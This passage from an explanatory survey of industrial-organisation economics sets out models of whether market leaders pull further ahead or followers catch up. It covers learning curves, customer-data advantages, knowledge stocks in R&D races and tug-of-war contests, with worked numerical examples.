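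Reversing the condition for action-reaction, so that joint profits are higher when the gap is wide, is not enough to produce increasing dominance. A rival left far behind earns little from its old technology, so it will pay more for the next one. The leader then has to bid more in every later auction to stay ahead, and this can cost more than the wide gap is worth.

Tough competition for customers can therefore lead to a single dominant firm, while milder competition keeps two firms close together. When leadership alternates, both firms' costs fall and so do prices. But when one firm always wins under price competition, its costs fall and its price may not, because the only limit on what it can charge comes from a rival that still has the old technology. Vickers conjectured the link with quantity and price competition but did not prove it, since the proofs concern general patterns of profit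 and not a fully specified market. According to Gilbert, Jan Boone later found similarly that the most efficient firm places the highest value on a new process when competition is aggressive, and the least efficient firm places the highest value on it when competition is weak.

### Joint payoffs and the cost of effort

In each of these auctions, the firm whose victory produces the higher joint payoff wins. In the quantity example, the high-cost firm's value exceeds its rival's by 2.08 − 2.00 = 0.08, which is also the difference between the joint profits of 4.14 and 4.06. The two differences are equal because each firm's value is its profit if it wins minus its profit if it loses.

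Budd and colleagues found that roughly the same principle holds when luck and continuous effort determine the gap between two firms. The gap tends to move in the direction that increases their joint payoff. Suppose that a slightly wider gap would raise the leader's continuation value by 3 and lower the follower's by 2, for a joint gain of 1. The leader then has more to gain by widening the gap than the follower has by narrowing it, so the leader works harder and the gap tends to widen.

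Joint payoffs are the firms' joint profits from selling their products minus their joint spending on effort. The joint-profit effect is a more general form of the efficiency effect. If the firms together earn more when they are far apart, the gap between them tends to grow.

The joint-cost effects come from the cost of the firms' effort. Profits may change sharply when the firms are nearly level, as they do under price competition, where even a small cost advantage wins the whole market. Both firms then work hard when they are level, so their combined costs are high. At the end of the range, a leader can get no further ahead and has less to work for, and the resulting savings can make that position more attractive. Steinmetz (2008) briefly summarizes the model in *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* and reports that it most often produces increasing dominance.

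Budd and colleagues also found, by numerical simulation, that a pattern of effort can sustain itself. Suppose both firms expect any lead to be short-lived. A small lead is then worth little, so they spend little when they are close together. When the gap is wide, the follower works hard to close it and the leader spends money to slow the follower down. Say that a wide gap brings joint profits of 9 a year and joint effort costs of 3, for a joint payoff of 6, while a narrow gap brings profits of 7.56 and costs of 1, for a payoff of 6.56. The follower then has more to gain from closing the gap than the leader has from keeping it open, so the follower works harder and leads are short-lived, as both firms expected.

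If the same two firms expected leads to last, they would fight hard while level and relax once one was clearly ahead. A wide gap would then save effort as well as bring in higher profits, so the leader would work harder. The pattern can therefore depend on what the firms expect of each other. This is how the follower can work harder in some equilibria even though all the other effects favour the leader, and why data on costs and demand may not be enough to predict the pattern.

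### Which effect is stronger in a given industry

In a race like Reinganum's, three quantities determine whether the efficiency effect or the replacement effect is stronger: the joint profit that a second firm would destroy, the old profit that the innovation would displace, and the speed at which a rival would succeed if the incumbent did nothing. The third is the hardest to observe and can change which effect is stronger. In the example with a new unit cost of 4, both rows of the table have the same demand and production costs. The incumbent works harder in one row and the entrant in the other only because research costs differ.

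The amount of old profit at risk depends on the kind of innovation. A cheaper process makes the old process useless to its owner, but a new product may sell alongside the old one. Gilbert points out that a monopolist with both products can charge different customers different prices, so it may earn more from the new product than an entrant could. When the innovation is not drastic, a monopolist can gain more than an entrant if the new product suits different tastes, but Moresi and Schwartz (2023) found in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* that it cannot if the new product is simply a better version of the old one.

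The identity of past winners is weak evidence about which firm had the stronger incentive. Gilbert gives the example of an incumbent that invests twice as much as each of eight equally capable challengers. The incumbent has only a 20 per cent chance of making the next discovery, so a challenger will usually win.

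## The view that experience compounds: learning curves

A firm that has made more of a product can usually make the next unit more cheaply, because its staff have found better ways to do the work. Economists call this learning by doing. If lower costs bring more sales, and more sales bring more experience, an early lead might keep growing even without patent protection. In these models, the leader is the firm that has sold more so far. A firm invests in experience by charging less, or producing more, than would maximise its profit today.

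### What a lead in experience is worth

Studies of learning usually assume that unit cost falls by a fixed share each time a firm's total past output doubles. On an 80 per cent curve, each doubling brings the cost down to 80 per cent of what it was:

| Units made so far | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the latest unit | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51.2 | 41.0 |

Unit number *n* costs 100 × n^(−0.322), where −0.322 is the base-2 logarithm of 0.8.

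A leader that has made twice as many units as its rival always has costs 20 per cent lower, but the saving in money shrinks as output grows. If the first unit costs 100, the saving per unit is 20 when the leader has made two units and the follower one, but only 10.2 when they have made sixteen and eight. To stay this far ahead, the leader must keep selling twice as much as the follower. If the two firms sell equal amounts from this one-unit lead onwards, the leader will have made nine units when the follower has made eight, and its cost advantage will have fallen to 1.9. To preserve the original advantage of 20 until the follower has made sixteen units, the leader would need to have made 128.

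Learning alone therefore narrows the gap between the two firms' costs. To increase its cost advantage, the leader must also outsell its rival by a wide margin, and it needs an incentive to do so.

### Why the leader may charge less

Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, study two firms that sell slightly different products to one buyer after another and set prices without knowing each buyer's tastes. They define increasing dominance as the leader being more likely than the follower to make the next sale, and "increasing increasing dominance" as that chance rising with the length of the lead.

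A leader may charge less because of the cost advantage it already holds or the prize from moving further ahead. The prize is the difference between what the firm will earn later if it makes this sale and what it will earn if its rival does.

Suppose that the leader has made one unit and the follower none, that both are on the 80 per cent curve, and that only two buyers remain. Each buyer prefers one firm's product by some amount between 0 and 30, with every preference in either direction equally likely. If a firm has cost *k* and its rival has cost *m*, the firm's best price is 30 + (2k + m)/3. Its chance of making the sale is 1/2 + (m − k)/180, and its expected profit is 60 times the square of that chance. Working backwards from the second buyer:

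1. If the leader makes the first sale, the firms face the second buyer with costs of 70.2 and 100. The leader then expects to earn 26.6 and the follower 6.7.
2. If the follower makes the first sale, both have costs of 80, and each expects to earn 15.
3. The first sale therefore carries a prize of 11.6 for the leader and 8.3 for the follower. Each firm subtracts its prize from its cost when it sets its first price, so the leader behaves as if its cost were 68.4 and the follower as if its cost were 91.7.

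The leader charges 106.2 and the follower 114.0, which gives the leader a 63 per cent chance of the sale. If both ignored the future, they would charge 116.7 and 123.3, and the leader's chance would be 61 per cent. The prize makes both firms cut their prices by about 10 but adds little to the leader's advantage, which comes mostly from the cost gap of 20.

The joint-profit effect again makes the leader's prize larger, here by 3.3, because the two firms together earn 33.3 from the second buyer if the gap widens and only 30 if it closes.

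This kind of price cutting lowers the firms' profits. If both started with no experience and competed for two buyers, each would expect to earn 24.1 in total, compared with 30 if nobody could learn and costs stayed at 100. Cabral and Riordan showed that learning makes the firms worse off whenever their stronger form of dominance holds, even though society gains from the cheaper production.

### When the prize favours the follower

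The prize can also work against the leader. Suppose learning stops after one unit. The leader's cost then can't fall below 80, and a single sale would bring the follower's cost down to the same level. A new buyer arrives every year forever, and both firms value next year's money at 90% of this year's.

Once the follower has made a sale, neither firm can learn any more, so neither has a reason to cut its price for future gain, and each firm's position is worth 150. Until then, the follower keeps its price low to gain experience, which also holds down the leader's profits. The follower's position is worth 132.0 and the leader's is worth 151.9, so the leader gains only 1.9 by keeping the follower inexperienced.

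After discounting, the prize for the next sale is 1.7 for the leader and 16.2 for the follower. The difference of 14.4 offsets most of the leader's cost advantage, and its chance of making the sale drops to 53 per cent. If the firms value next year's money at 0.99 of this year's, the leader's chance is 50.3 per cent. This is still increasing dominance by Cabral and Riordan's definition, but such a small advantage would be hard to see in sales figures.

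Cabral and Riordan proved that the leader is the favourite if firms place sufficiently little or sufficiently great weight on the future. Between these extremes the leader may not be the favourite, as they showed with examples in which learning ends after two sales. For this to happen, the follower's advantage in the prize must be at least as large as the leader's advantage in costs. Athey and Schmutzler later overstated the result by describing the model as always producing increasing dominance.

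The leader has a further reason to cut prices if its rival can save money by leaving the market, because a low price may make the leader the only seller sooner. Cabral and Riordan offered this as a new theory of predatory pricing, which means charging low prices to drive out a competitor. They developed a narrower definition of predation in *The learning curve, predation and antitrust* (1997), where firms choose quantities instead of prices and the main concern is the effect on consumers.

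### When firms forget

In the last example, the follower is certain to catch up eventually because experience never fades. In real firms, trained staff leave and skills decay when nobody uses them. *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) adds this loss of experience to a model much like Cabral and Riordan's. A firm gains a unit of know-how when it makes a sale, and in any period it may also lose one. The more know-how it has, the more likely it is to lose some.

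Forgetting might seem to protect the follower, since the leader has more to forget. It can do the opposite, by preventing the follower from ever building up experience. Suppose that one buyer arrives each period and that a firm with *n* units of know-how loses one of them with probability 1 − 0.95^n. Each firm's know-how then tends towards the level at which losses balance gains:

| Firm's share of sales | Know-how at which gains and losses balance | Unit cost on the 80 per cent curve |
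|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 45 units | 29 |
| 50% | about 14 units | 43 |
| 10% | about 2 units | 80 |

If the firms share the market equally, their costs stay equal. If one firm makes nine-tenths of the sales, its costs settle at slightly more than a third of its rival's, so it can easily keep outselling the rival. If firms did not forget, even one with a tenth of the sales would eventually work its way down the learning curve.

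The possibility of a lasting lead also affects prices. When the firms are nearly level, the next few sales may decide which will dominate, so both may charge less than the product costs to make. Once one firm is clearly ahead, the follower has little to gain from a long price war and may stop fighting. Besanko and colleagues found cases like this, but also cases where the two firms price less aggressively and stay close together.

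Both can be equilibria with the same costs and the same demand, which makes an industry harder to predict. Without forgetting, know-how never falls, so the model can be solved backwards from the bottom of both learning curves to a single answer. Forgetting lets firms return to positions they have left, so there is no fixed end point to work back from. Firms that expect a lead to last will fight hard for it, which helps to make it last. Budd and colleagues found a similar role for expectations in their model of effort.

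### Why an improvement is worth more to the larger firm

The leader's cost advantage also matters outside learning by doing. In the market from the previous section, the price is 10 − Q and the firms compete in quantities. If their unit costs are 5 and 6, the leader sells 2 units and earns 4, while the follower sells 1 unit and earns 1. If the leader cut its unit cost by 1, its profit would rise by 3.11, to 7.11, whereas the same cut by the follower would raise its profit by only 1.78, to 2.78. The leader gains more because it applies the saving to more units.

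Athey and Schmutzler turned this observation into general conditions. A firm's own progress must make further investment more valuable to it, and a rival's progress must make investment less valuable. Each firm's investment must also reduce the return on the others' investment, and the cost of improving must not rise too steeply as a firm gets ahead. Under these conditions, leaders invest more if firms consider only current profits. This holds for any number of firms, provided that they differ only in how far they have progressed and that the model has only one solution. A variant of the result covers price competition, where one firm's price cut usually encourages the others to cut their prices too.

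The last condition is hard to satisfy with learning curves, because the follower learns much more from a sale than the leader does. For firms that look ahead, Athey and Schmutzler still show that the leader produces more if the curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, as it may be in the early stages, or if firms discount the future heavily. The result can fail if firms are patient.

Small improvements and new technologies differ in a similar way. In the example above, both firms could lower their costs by the same amount. In Vickers's auctions, they compete for the same new technology, so winning it would lower the high-cost firm's costs by more.

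Athey and Schmutzler also warn that market shares may become more equal if past gains wear away fast enough, even though the leader invests more than its rivals in every period. Forgetting can therefore preserve or erase a lead, depending on whether the leader's extra sales replace the experience it loses.

### Learning from customers' data

Some firms learn mainly from the people who use their products. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, give the example of Google Maps, whose traffic predictions improve as more drivers use it. This kind of learning makes a product more valuable to customers, while ordinary learning by doing makes it cheaper to produce.

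In the basic model, two firms compete on price for identical customers, so one firm wins the whole market in each period. The winner's product then improves, and the same firm wins every later period more easily. But the first winner need not be the firm with more data, because customers care only about what they get today, while the firms also value future improvements and will sell at a loss to obtain them.

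Suppose that data adds 0, 4, 8 or 12 to the value of a product, depending on whether the firm has served the market for zero, one, two, or three or more periods. The incumbent has already reached 12 and can learn nothing more. The entrant starts at 0. If both firms value next period's money at 0.95 of this period's, the entrant's stream of improvements is worth as much as a constant

4 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) = 10.8

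in every period. The incumbent's data makes its product better by 12 today, but its competitive advantage is only 12 − 10.8 = 1.2. An entrant whose product is better by 2 for other reasons would take the market. It would have to charge at least 10 less than the incumbent in the first period, and would recover the loss later.

An entrant can also win because it keeps learning for longer. If the incumbent's data were worth at most 10 and the entrant's could still reach 12, the entrant would win with no other advantage, since its figure of 10.8 is more than 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the entrant's figure falls to 9.8 and the incumbent keeps the market. Increasing dominance therefore depends on how much each firm has left to learn and how long it will wait, as well as on who has more data now.

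In an article for executives, summarised in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t*, Hagiu writes more bluntly that the belief in an unbeatable advantage from customer data is "usually wrong". The model shows how that belief can be wrong, but not how often, because that depends on the learning curves of real products.

A product may also learn about each customer separately, as a smart thermostat does when it adapts to a household's habits. A customer who switches has to start again with a product that has no data on them. Hagiu and Wright found that the same firm wins as when data is pooled, but it earns less. Customers who expect to stay with one firm benefit from keeping its rival strong, so the winner has to offer them a better price.

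Customers' reluctance to switch can even help the smaller firm. Athey and Schmutzler cite a model by Beggs and Klemperer in which the smaller firm tends to catch up. A firm with many loyal customers loses more by cutting its price, so it leaves more of the new customers to its rival.

When a firm improves its product by learning both from each customer and from everyone else, customers have a reason to choose whichever product they expect others to choose. Hagiu and Wright think this is probably true of Google's search engine, even though switching to Bing costs nothing. These expectations can keep a firm ahead even when its rival could offer customers more.

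### When the rival learns too

All these advantages shrink if experience spreads between firms. Diffusion is the progress the follower makes from the leader's discoveries rather than its own research. Production experience can spread similarly, through suppliers or departing staff. Suppose the leader has made 16 units and the follower 8. On the 80 per cent curve, the leader's cost advantage is 10.2. If each firm also learns half as much from its rival's output as from its own, the leader has the equivalent of 20 units of experience and the follower 16, and the advantage falls to 2.8. The leader also has less reason to cut its price, because its rival now learns from every extra sale.

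The follower may try less hard as well. Hagiu and Wright considered a rule that might force the incumbent to share its data at the end of any period. In the example with a data advantage of 12, if the chance of sharing is one-half each period, an entrant would need a product that is better by 8.8, instead of 1.2, to be willing to compete for the market before the data arrives. The entrant has little reason to sell at a heavy loss to gain experience that it may soon get for free.

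An entrant whose product is better by 5 would have taken the market at once without the data-sharing rule, but with the rule it waits two periods on average. An entrant with an advantage of only 0.5 would never have won without the rule, but takes over as soon as it receives the data. Sharing makes the lead easier to overturn eventually, but it can delay the challenge and leave customers paying more in the meantime.

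Recent work applies these ideas to foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that other companies adapt for their own products. An OECD policy brief describes the market for these models as dynamic over the past three years, though it also finds lasting structural risks in the wider AI supply chain. This dynamism suggests that no company has a data advantage strong enough to shut out every rival, though companies could still have a weaker data advantage or gain experience that carries over from one model to the next.

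Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, examined why this last condition matters. In their two-period model, the experience belongs to the company that adapts the AI model for users. The more this company uses the incumbent's model, the cheaper further adaptation becomes, which gives it a reason to stay with the incumbent. When this learning is strong, the incumbent charges a low fee at first to build up usage. It can then make its model more open, even though openness also makes the rival's model easier to adapt.

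A law requiring full openness can backfire by leading the incumbent to raise its low fee. The higher fee discourages early use, and that loss can outweigh the later benefit of easier switching. Xu and colleagues found that this problem can disappear when experience with one model also helps with another.

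## The view that followers work harder: stored knowledge and catch-up effort

In the learning-curve models, experience lowers production costs, which gives the leading firm more reason to sell. Stored knowledge can have the opposite effect in research. A laboratory that already has a good chance of making the discovery gains less from another month's work, so it may slow down while its rival works harder to catch up. This is the main theoretical case for action-reaction. Doraszelski worked it out for two firms that differ only in how much they know.

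### A race with a stock of knowledge

Each firm has a stock of knowledge, z, which grows with its research effort, u, and decays at a rate δ because firms forget:

dz/dt = u − δz

The firm's hazard rate depends on both current effort and stored knowledge:

h = λu + γz^ψ

Here λ measures how much current effort helps and γ how much knowledge helps. If γ is zero, knowledge has no effect and the race is memoryless. Returns to knowledge are diminishing if ψ is below 1, constant if it equals 1, and increasing if it is above 1. The first firm to make the discovery wins a prize, P, and the other receives a smaller one, for instance by selling an imitation.

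Research that involves growing bacterial cultures, for example, fits these equations. Effort is the number of cultures a firm starts each year, and knowledge is the number still growing. A firm with many cultures still growing can make the discovery next month even if it starts no new ones.

With a yearly cost of u²/2, a firm's best effort is

u = λ(P − V) + V_z,

where V is its continuation value and V_z is the amount that one more unit of knowledge would add to it. The two terms are two motives for working. The first is the chance of succeeding now, which would raise the firm's position from V to P. The second is the addition to its knowledge, which will help later if success does not come at once.

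### Why the leader can ease off

The pure knowledge effect is the fall in a firm's effort as its stored knowledge grows, because past work already gives it a good chance of success. The effect does not depend on having a rival. Suppose a lone firm has a prize of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, and, for simplicity, that its knowledge is fixed, so that only the first motive applies. With no knowledge, its effort is 0.358. If its knowledge alone gives it a hazard rate of 0.5, it cuts its effort to 0.148, although its total hazard rate rises to 0.648.

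When the leader faces a rival with no knowledge and the winner takes the whole prize, the leader's effort is 0.527 and the follower's is 0.750. If neither had any knowledge, each would have an effort of 0.696. The follower spends 28 per cent of the prize a year and the leader 14 per cent. The leader has less to gain from success because its position is already worth 0.473, compared with 0.250 for the follower.

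In multi-stage races, the pure progress effect makes a leader speed up as it nears the finish. In Doraszelski's race, which has no stages, more knowledge gives a firm a better chance of success at every moment, whether or not it keeps working.

### Five versions of the race

Doraszelski compared five versions, all with a discount rate of 0.105, a decay rate of 0.2 and a loser's prize one-fifth as large as the winner's. He set the winner's prize in each version so that two firms starting with no knowledge would take three years on average to make the discovery.

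| What determines the hazard rate | λ, γ, ψ | Winner's prize | Which firm spends more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current effort alone | 1, 0, – | 0.248 | Neither |
| Past effort alone | 0, 1, 1 | 0.137 | Follower |
| Both, constant returns to knowledge | 1, 1, 1 | 0.0435 | Follower |
| Both, diminishing returns | 1, 1, ½ | 0.0350 | Follower |
| Both, increasing returns | 1, 1, 2 | 0.1035 | Leader at first, follower later |

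The last row, where ψ is 2, is the important exception. A firm that raises its knowledge from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to its hazard rate, while a firm that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.11. Early in the race, this larger gain gives the leader more reason to invest than the follower, and it outweighs the pure knowledge effect. The follower is certain to spend more only once the two firms' stocks add up to about 0.64. That is more than half of their eventual total, since each stock settles at 0.54, where new effort just replaces what decays.

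Doraszelski also traced a race of this kind in which the leader starts with half of that final stock and the follower with nothing. The leader cuts its spending from the start. The follower begins by spending less than the leader, then raises its spending sharply and overtakes the leader.

To see how general these patterns were, Doraszelski solved the model for 1,458 combinations of prizes, decay rates and other parameters, half with constant returns and half with increasing returns. With constant returns, the follower always spent more. With increasing returns, the follower spent more from every position in only 13 per cent of cases, but the gap in knowledge shrank from every position in 68 per cent, because a larger stock loses more to decay. At a decay rate of 0.2, the gap would shrink by a fifth each year even if both firms spent the same.

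Doraszelski computed these results numerically rather than proving them. The approximations are very accurate in the five main versions. On a patent worth a million dollars, a firm would misjudge the value of the race by less than a cent. In the wider survey, Doraszelski discarded 3 per cent of the cases because the approximation was poor. Fewer than 1 per cent contradicted some of the findings, and Doraszelski discarded these as well, attributing the contradictions to numerical problems. The survey covers only ψ = 1 and ψ = 2, so it does not show how strongly returns must increase before the leader starts to outspend the follower.

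### How a firm responds to its rival's progress

A firm responds aggressively if it spends more when its rival's knowledge grows, and submissively if it spends less. Followers in multi-stage races usually respond submissively. In Doraszelski's model, the response depends mainly on how much knowledge the firm itself has.

A rival's progress strengthens a firm's motive to succeed now, because waiting becomes more dangerous, but weakens its motive to build knowledge, because a shorter race leaves less time to use it. The table below shows both effects for a winner's prize of 1, no prize for the loser, a discount rate of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.2. Each firm's existing knowledge gives it a constant hazard rate at no cost, and λ is 1, so the incentive to work is the sum of the two motives.

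| Firm's own hazard rate | Rival's hazard rate | Gain from winning now | Value of one more unit of knowledge | Incentive to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.65 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.70 |

When a rival advances, the race becomes shorter. A firm that knows little has little to lose if its rival wins, so the shorter race matters more than the threat of losing, and the firm's incentive falls from 2.00 to 1.65. A firm that knows a lot was relying on having time to succeed, so its incentive rises from 0.38 to 0.70.

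Doraszelski found that when only past effort counts, a firm responds aggressively if its knowledge is at least 0.69 plus about half of its rival's, a condition that only a leader can meet. When current effort also counts, with constant returns, a much smaller stock of knowledge is enough. For example, a follower with a stock of 0.28 would respond aggressively to a leader with 0.30.

A larger prize makes an aggressive response more likely. In Doraszelski's constant-returns version, firms responded submissively when the winner's prize was a tenth of its original value and aggressively when it was ten times the original. Both firms work harder when there is more to win, so the race ends sooner, and a firm can afford a burst of effort that would be too expensive to keep up for years.

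Doraszelski's introduction cites the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all human DNA. After the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998, the project greatly increased its pace and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. But Celera was the underdog, so the example shows a leader responding aggressively and does not show that followers work harder than leaders. In Doraszelski's simulations, such responses matter less than the pure knowledge effect, and a leader usually slows down even as its rival gains on it.

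### Outspending the leader and still losing

A follower that spends more than the leader may narrow the gap and still be likely to lose. Doraszelski simulated a race with constant returns in which the leader starts with one and a half times the stock at which knowledge would eventually settle, and the follower starts with nothing. The follower spends more throughout. It would have a 14 per cent chance of making the discovery first if the discovery came at the very start, and it has a 28 per cent chance over the whole race. The leader can ease off because it loses so little of its advantage by doing so.

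The same happens in the simpler example with fixed knowledge. The follower spends twice as much as the leader, but the leader's total hazard rate is 1.03 against the follower's 0.75, so the leader wins 58 per cent of the time. Both races count as action-reaction, even though the leader is more likely to win.

In Doraszelski's model, the follower narrows the leader's lead in knowledge but never overtakes the leader. Luck affects the discovery but not the growth of knowledge, and two firms with equal stocks of knowledge make the same choices, so a follower that caught up would stay level. The follower can win only by being lucky while it is still behind.

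The cost rule also keeps the follower in the race. A very small effort costs almost nothing, so some effort is always worthwhile. A firm that had to pay to keep its laboratory open might quit instead, as in the two-stage race.

### When knowledge is useless without current work

Because Doraszelski's formula adds past and current effort together, a firm with enough knowledge can make the discovery without further effort. A referee compared this to earning a doctorate and then making great discoveries from the couch. Doraszelski suggested that multiplying past and current effort would give the leader more reason to work, and Wang (2016) tested this in *R&D, patents and innovation*.

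In Wang's version, the hazard rate is u × z. A unit of effort adds 0.5 to the hazard rate of a firm with a stock of 0.5, but only 0.1 to that of a firm with a stock of 0.1. The effort formula becomes

u = z(P − V) + V_z,

so knowledge now multiplies the gain from winning. The pure knowledge effect disappears and the leader spends more than the follower, which is increasing dominance.

This result has a serious weakness. Wang kept the prize of 0.0435, which Doraszelski had chosen to make the race last three years when effort and knowledge are added together. When the two are multiplied instead, that prize is too small to keep the firms working. With starting stocks of 0.5 and 0, both firms' efforts and knowledge fall almost to zero, and the chance that either ever makes the discovery is only 3.84 per cent. The calculation shows that the pattern can reverse, but not what would happen in a race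 the firms were likely to finish.

Wang also allowed for diffusion by letting each firm learn from its rival's knowledge in proportion to its own effort. When effort and knowledge add together, diffusion makes the follower work harder at the start and the leader less hard, and shortens the expected length of the race from 1.86 to 1.79 years. When they multiply, diffusion makes almost no difference. But Smrkolj and Wagener (2017) found, in a model of research into cheaper production, that a high level of diffusion can make it harder for the follower to catch up.

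### Knowledge and market position together

The prize in Doraszelski's race is fixed, but the value of a real discovery may depend on what each firm already sells. *Dynamic investment strategies and leadership in product innovation* (Dawid, Keoula and colleagues, 2023) models two manufacturers that share an established market and race to add a new product that partly competes with the old one. Each firm has stocks of research knowledge and production capacity.

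If the firms have equal capacity, the firm with less knowledge spends more on research, as in Doraszelski's race. The firm with more knowledge spends more only if it is much smaller in the established market. This is mostly due to the replacement effect, because the new product lowers the price of the old one and the larger firm has more sales to lose.

Suppose, as in their main example, that the hazard rate is 0.2 times current investment plus 0.2 times knowledge. A leader with a knowledge stock of 1.0 that invests 0.5 has a hazard rate of 0.30. A follower with a stock of 0.6 that invests 0.7 has a hazard rate of 0.26, so it is less likely to succeed first despite investing more. If the leader had a large established business to protect and cut its investment to 0.2, its hazard rate would fall to 0.24, and the follower would be more likely to succeed first. In a working paper of the same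 title, Dawid, Keoula and colleagues (2020) mapped the positions in which each outcome occurs.

They also found that firms always respond submissively to a rival's knowledge, for every set of parameters they tried. A rival that knows a lot will soon bring out its own version of the new product, so the winner has the market to itself for less time. The rival's progress reduces the prize, which cannot happen in Doraszelski's race.

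Steinmetz added the same kind of knowledge to a model in which firms compete on price and repeatedly make cost-cutting innovations, one step at a time. Even without stored knowledge, the follower outspends the leader in this model, at least when firms do not discount the future, and the leader works harder as its lead grows. When stored knowledge is added, the leader instead works less hard as its lead grows.

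This second result holds only under strong simplifications. It assumes that current effort helps a firm only by adding to its knowledge. Steinmetz also held the gap fixed while effort and knowledge settled at steady levels, although the gap keeps changing in the model. The result compares a leader with itself at different distances ahead, so it does not establish that the follower spends more than the leader once both have stored knowledge.

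## How luck and smaller prizes keep a follower trying

In Doraszelski's race, a follower can make the discovery by luck while it is still behind. In the race where two firms take turns, luck plays no part and the follower gives up. A follower's willingness to continue therefore depends on whether greater effort makes winning each step certain or only more likely.

### Two rules for winning a battle

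Economists often treat each step as a battle in which both rivals choose their effort at the same time. A rule called a contest success function turns those efforts into each rival's chance of winning, and two such functions are common.

In an all-pay auction, everyone pays for their effort, not just the winner as in Gilbert and Newbery's patent auction, and whoever makes the most effort is certain to win. Neither side can settle on a fixed amount, because its rival could beat it by spending slightly more, so each chooses its spending at random. If both sides value victory at 100, each is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100. A side that spends 30 wins 30 per cent of the time, so its winnings average 30, which only covers its spending.

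Under the Tullock rule, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If one side supplies 30 units and its rival supplies 10, the rival still wins a quarter of the time.

Suppose victory is worth 100 to one side and 80 to the other, and each unit of effort costs 1. In the all-pay auction, the stronger side wins 60 per cent of the time and expects a profit of 20, while the weaker side expects zero. Under the Tullock rule, the stronger side wins almost as often, 56 per cent of the time, but both sides spend less and the weaker side expects a profit of 15.8. In a longer contest, this difference affects whether a follower gains anything by drawing level.

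### One fight and then a walkover

Konrad and Kovenock (2005), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, solved a tug-of-war in which every battle is an all-pay auction. Suppose that the prize is 100, that a side needs a lead of two victories to win it, and that both sides value next period's money at 0.9 of this period's. The solution from a tie is:

1. The winner of the first battle is one victory ahead. It wins the next battle unopposed and collects the prize two periods after the start. From the tie, that prize is worth 100 × 0.9² = 81.
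2. The loser of the first battle gets nothing, so both sides fight the first battle for 81. Each chooses an amount between 0 and 81 at random and spends 40.5 on average.
3. Each side has an even chance of gaining 81 and pays 40.5 for it, so its expected profit is zero.

The follower gives up after one defeat because a victory would only restore the tie, where it expects no profit. The leader can then win without spending anything, since the model awards the battle to the side with the advantage if neither makes an effort. This does not quite meet the investment test for increasing dominance, because both sides spend nothing, but the lead never shrinks.

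Konrad and Kovenock call the positions where the sides fight "tipping states". There are at most two, and they are next to each other. Everywhere else, one side has nothing to gain from winning the next battle, so neither side spends anything.

### Patience and unequal strength

A small difference in strength can change both the outcome and the cost of the contest. Suppose the prize is worth 110 to one side and 100 to the other. (A lower cost of effort would have the same effect as a higher value.) The tie is now worth 42.6 to the stronger side and still nothing to the weaker one.

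If the weaker side loses the first battle, it gives up as before. If the stronger side loses, it keeps fighting, because drawing level is worth something to it. It has a 21 per cent chance of winning the next battle and restoring the tie. The stronger side wins the contest 78 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent if a single battle decided it. The two sides together spend about 45 on average, compared with 81 when they are equal. Konrad and Kovenock suggest that such savings may help explain why many organisations and animal groups settle conflicts through a series of contests.

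If the stronger side values the prize more than 1/δ² times as much as the weaker side does, where δ is the discount factor, the weaker side doesn't fight even when the two are tied. In the example, δ is 0.9, so the critical ratio is 1.235. The ratio is the same for any contest that requires more than one victory. If both sides are more patient and δ is 0.99, an advantage of just over 2 per cent is enough.

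Patience has this effect because it makes distance less important. A side that is behind must wait longer for the prize, but a patient side minds the wait less. Suppose one side in a long tug-of-war values the prize one and a half times as much as the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stronger side is still the favourite when it is one victory behind, but not when it is two behind. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is still the favourite when it is twenty behind.

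### When effort only improves the odds

*Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* (Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan, 2020) replaced the all-pay auction with the Tullock rule, made the cost of effort rise with the square of effort, and left out discounting. In the model's solution, both sides make some effort in every battle until the contest ends, but the leader always tries harder.

The follower keeps trying because the tie is now worth something. If the prize is again 100 and a side needs a lead of two to win, each side expects a profit of 28.8 from the tie. A follower that is one victory behind has 28.8 to gain by drawing level. The leader has 71.2 at stake, since it will either win the prize of 100 or fall back to the tie. With squared costs, the ratio of efforts is the square root of the ratio of stakes, so the leader's effort is √(71.2/28.8), or 1.57, times the follower's.

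For longer leads, Karagözoğlu and colleagues derived a formula that gives each ratio from the one before. If *t* is the leader's effort divided by the follower's at one lead, and *s* is the same ratio when the lead is one victory longer, then

t²(3t + 2)/(t + 2) = s²(2s + 1)/(2s + 3).

At a tie, *t* is 1. The formula then gives ratios of 1.57 for a lead of one and 2.49 for a lead of two, so the leader wins the next battle 61 per cent of the time with a lead of one and 71 per cent with a lead of two. These ratios depend only on the size of the lead. A lead of one gives the same ratio whether the contest must be won by two victories or by ten, although both sides make less effort in the longer contest.

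The leader's effort is highest when it is one victory ahead and falls as its lead grows, but the follower's effort falls faster. This mild form of the discouragement effect leaves the follower a real chance. When a side needs a lead of two victories to win the contest, a side that is one ahead goes on to win 81 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if both sides always made equal effort.

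Karagözoğlu and colleagues argue that their model is closer to real contests, where the side that is behind seldom gives up at once. They cite a laboratory test of Konrad and Kovenock's version, in which players spent less than predicted in the first battle and more in later ones.

### How the cost of effort changes the result

The difference between the two tugs-of-war does not come from luck alone, because Karagözoğlu and colleagues also changed the cost of effort. Costs are linear if doubling the effort doubles the cost, and convex if each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before, as with squared costs.

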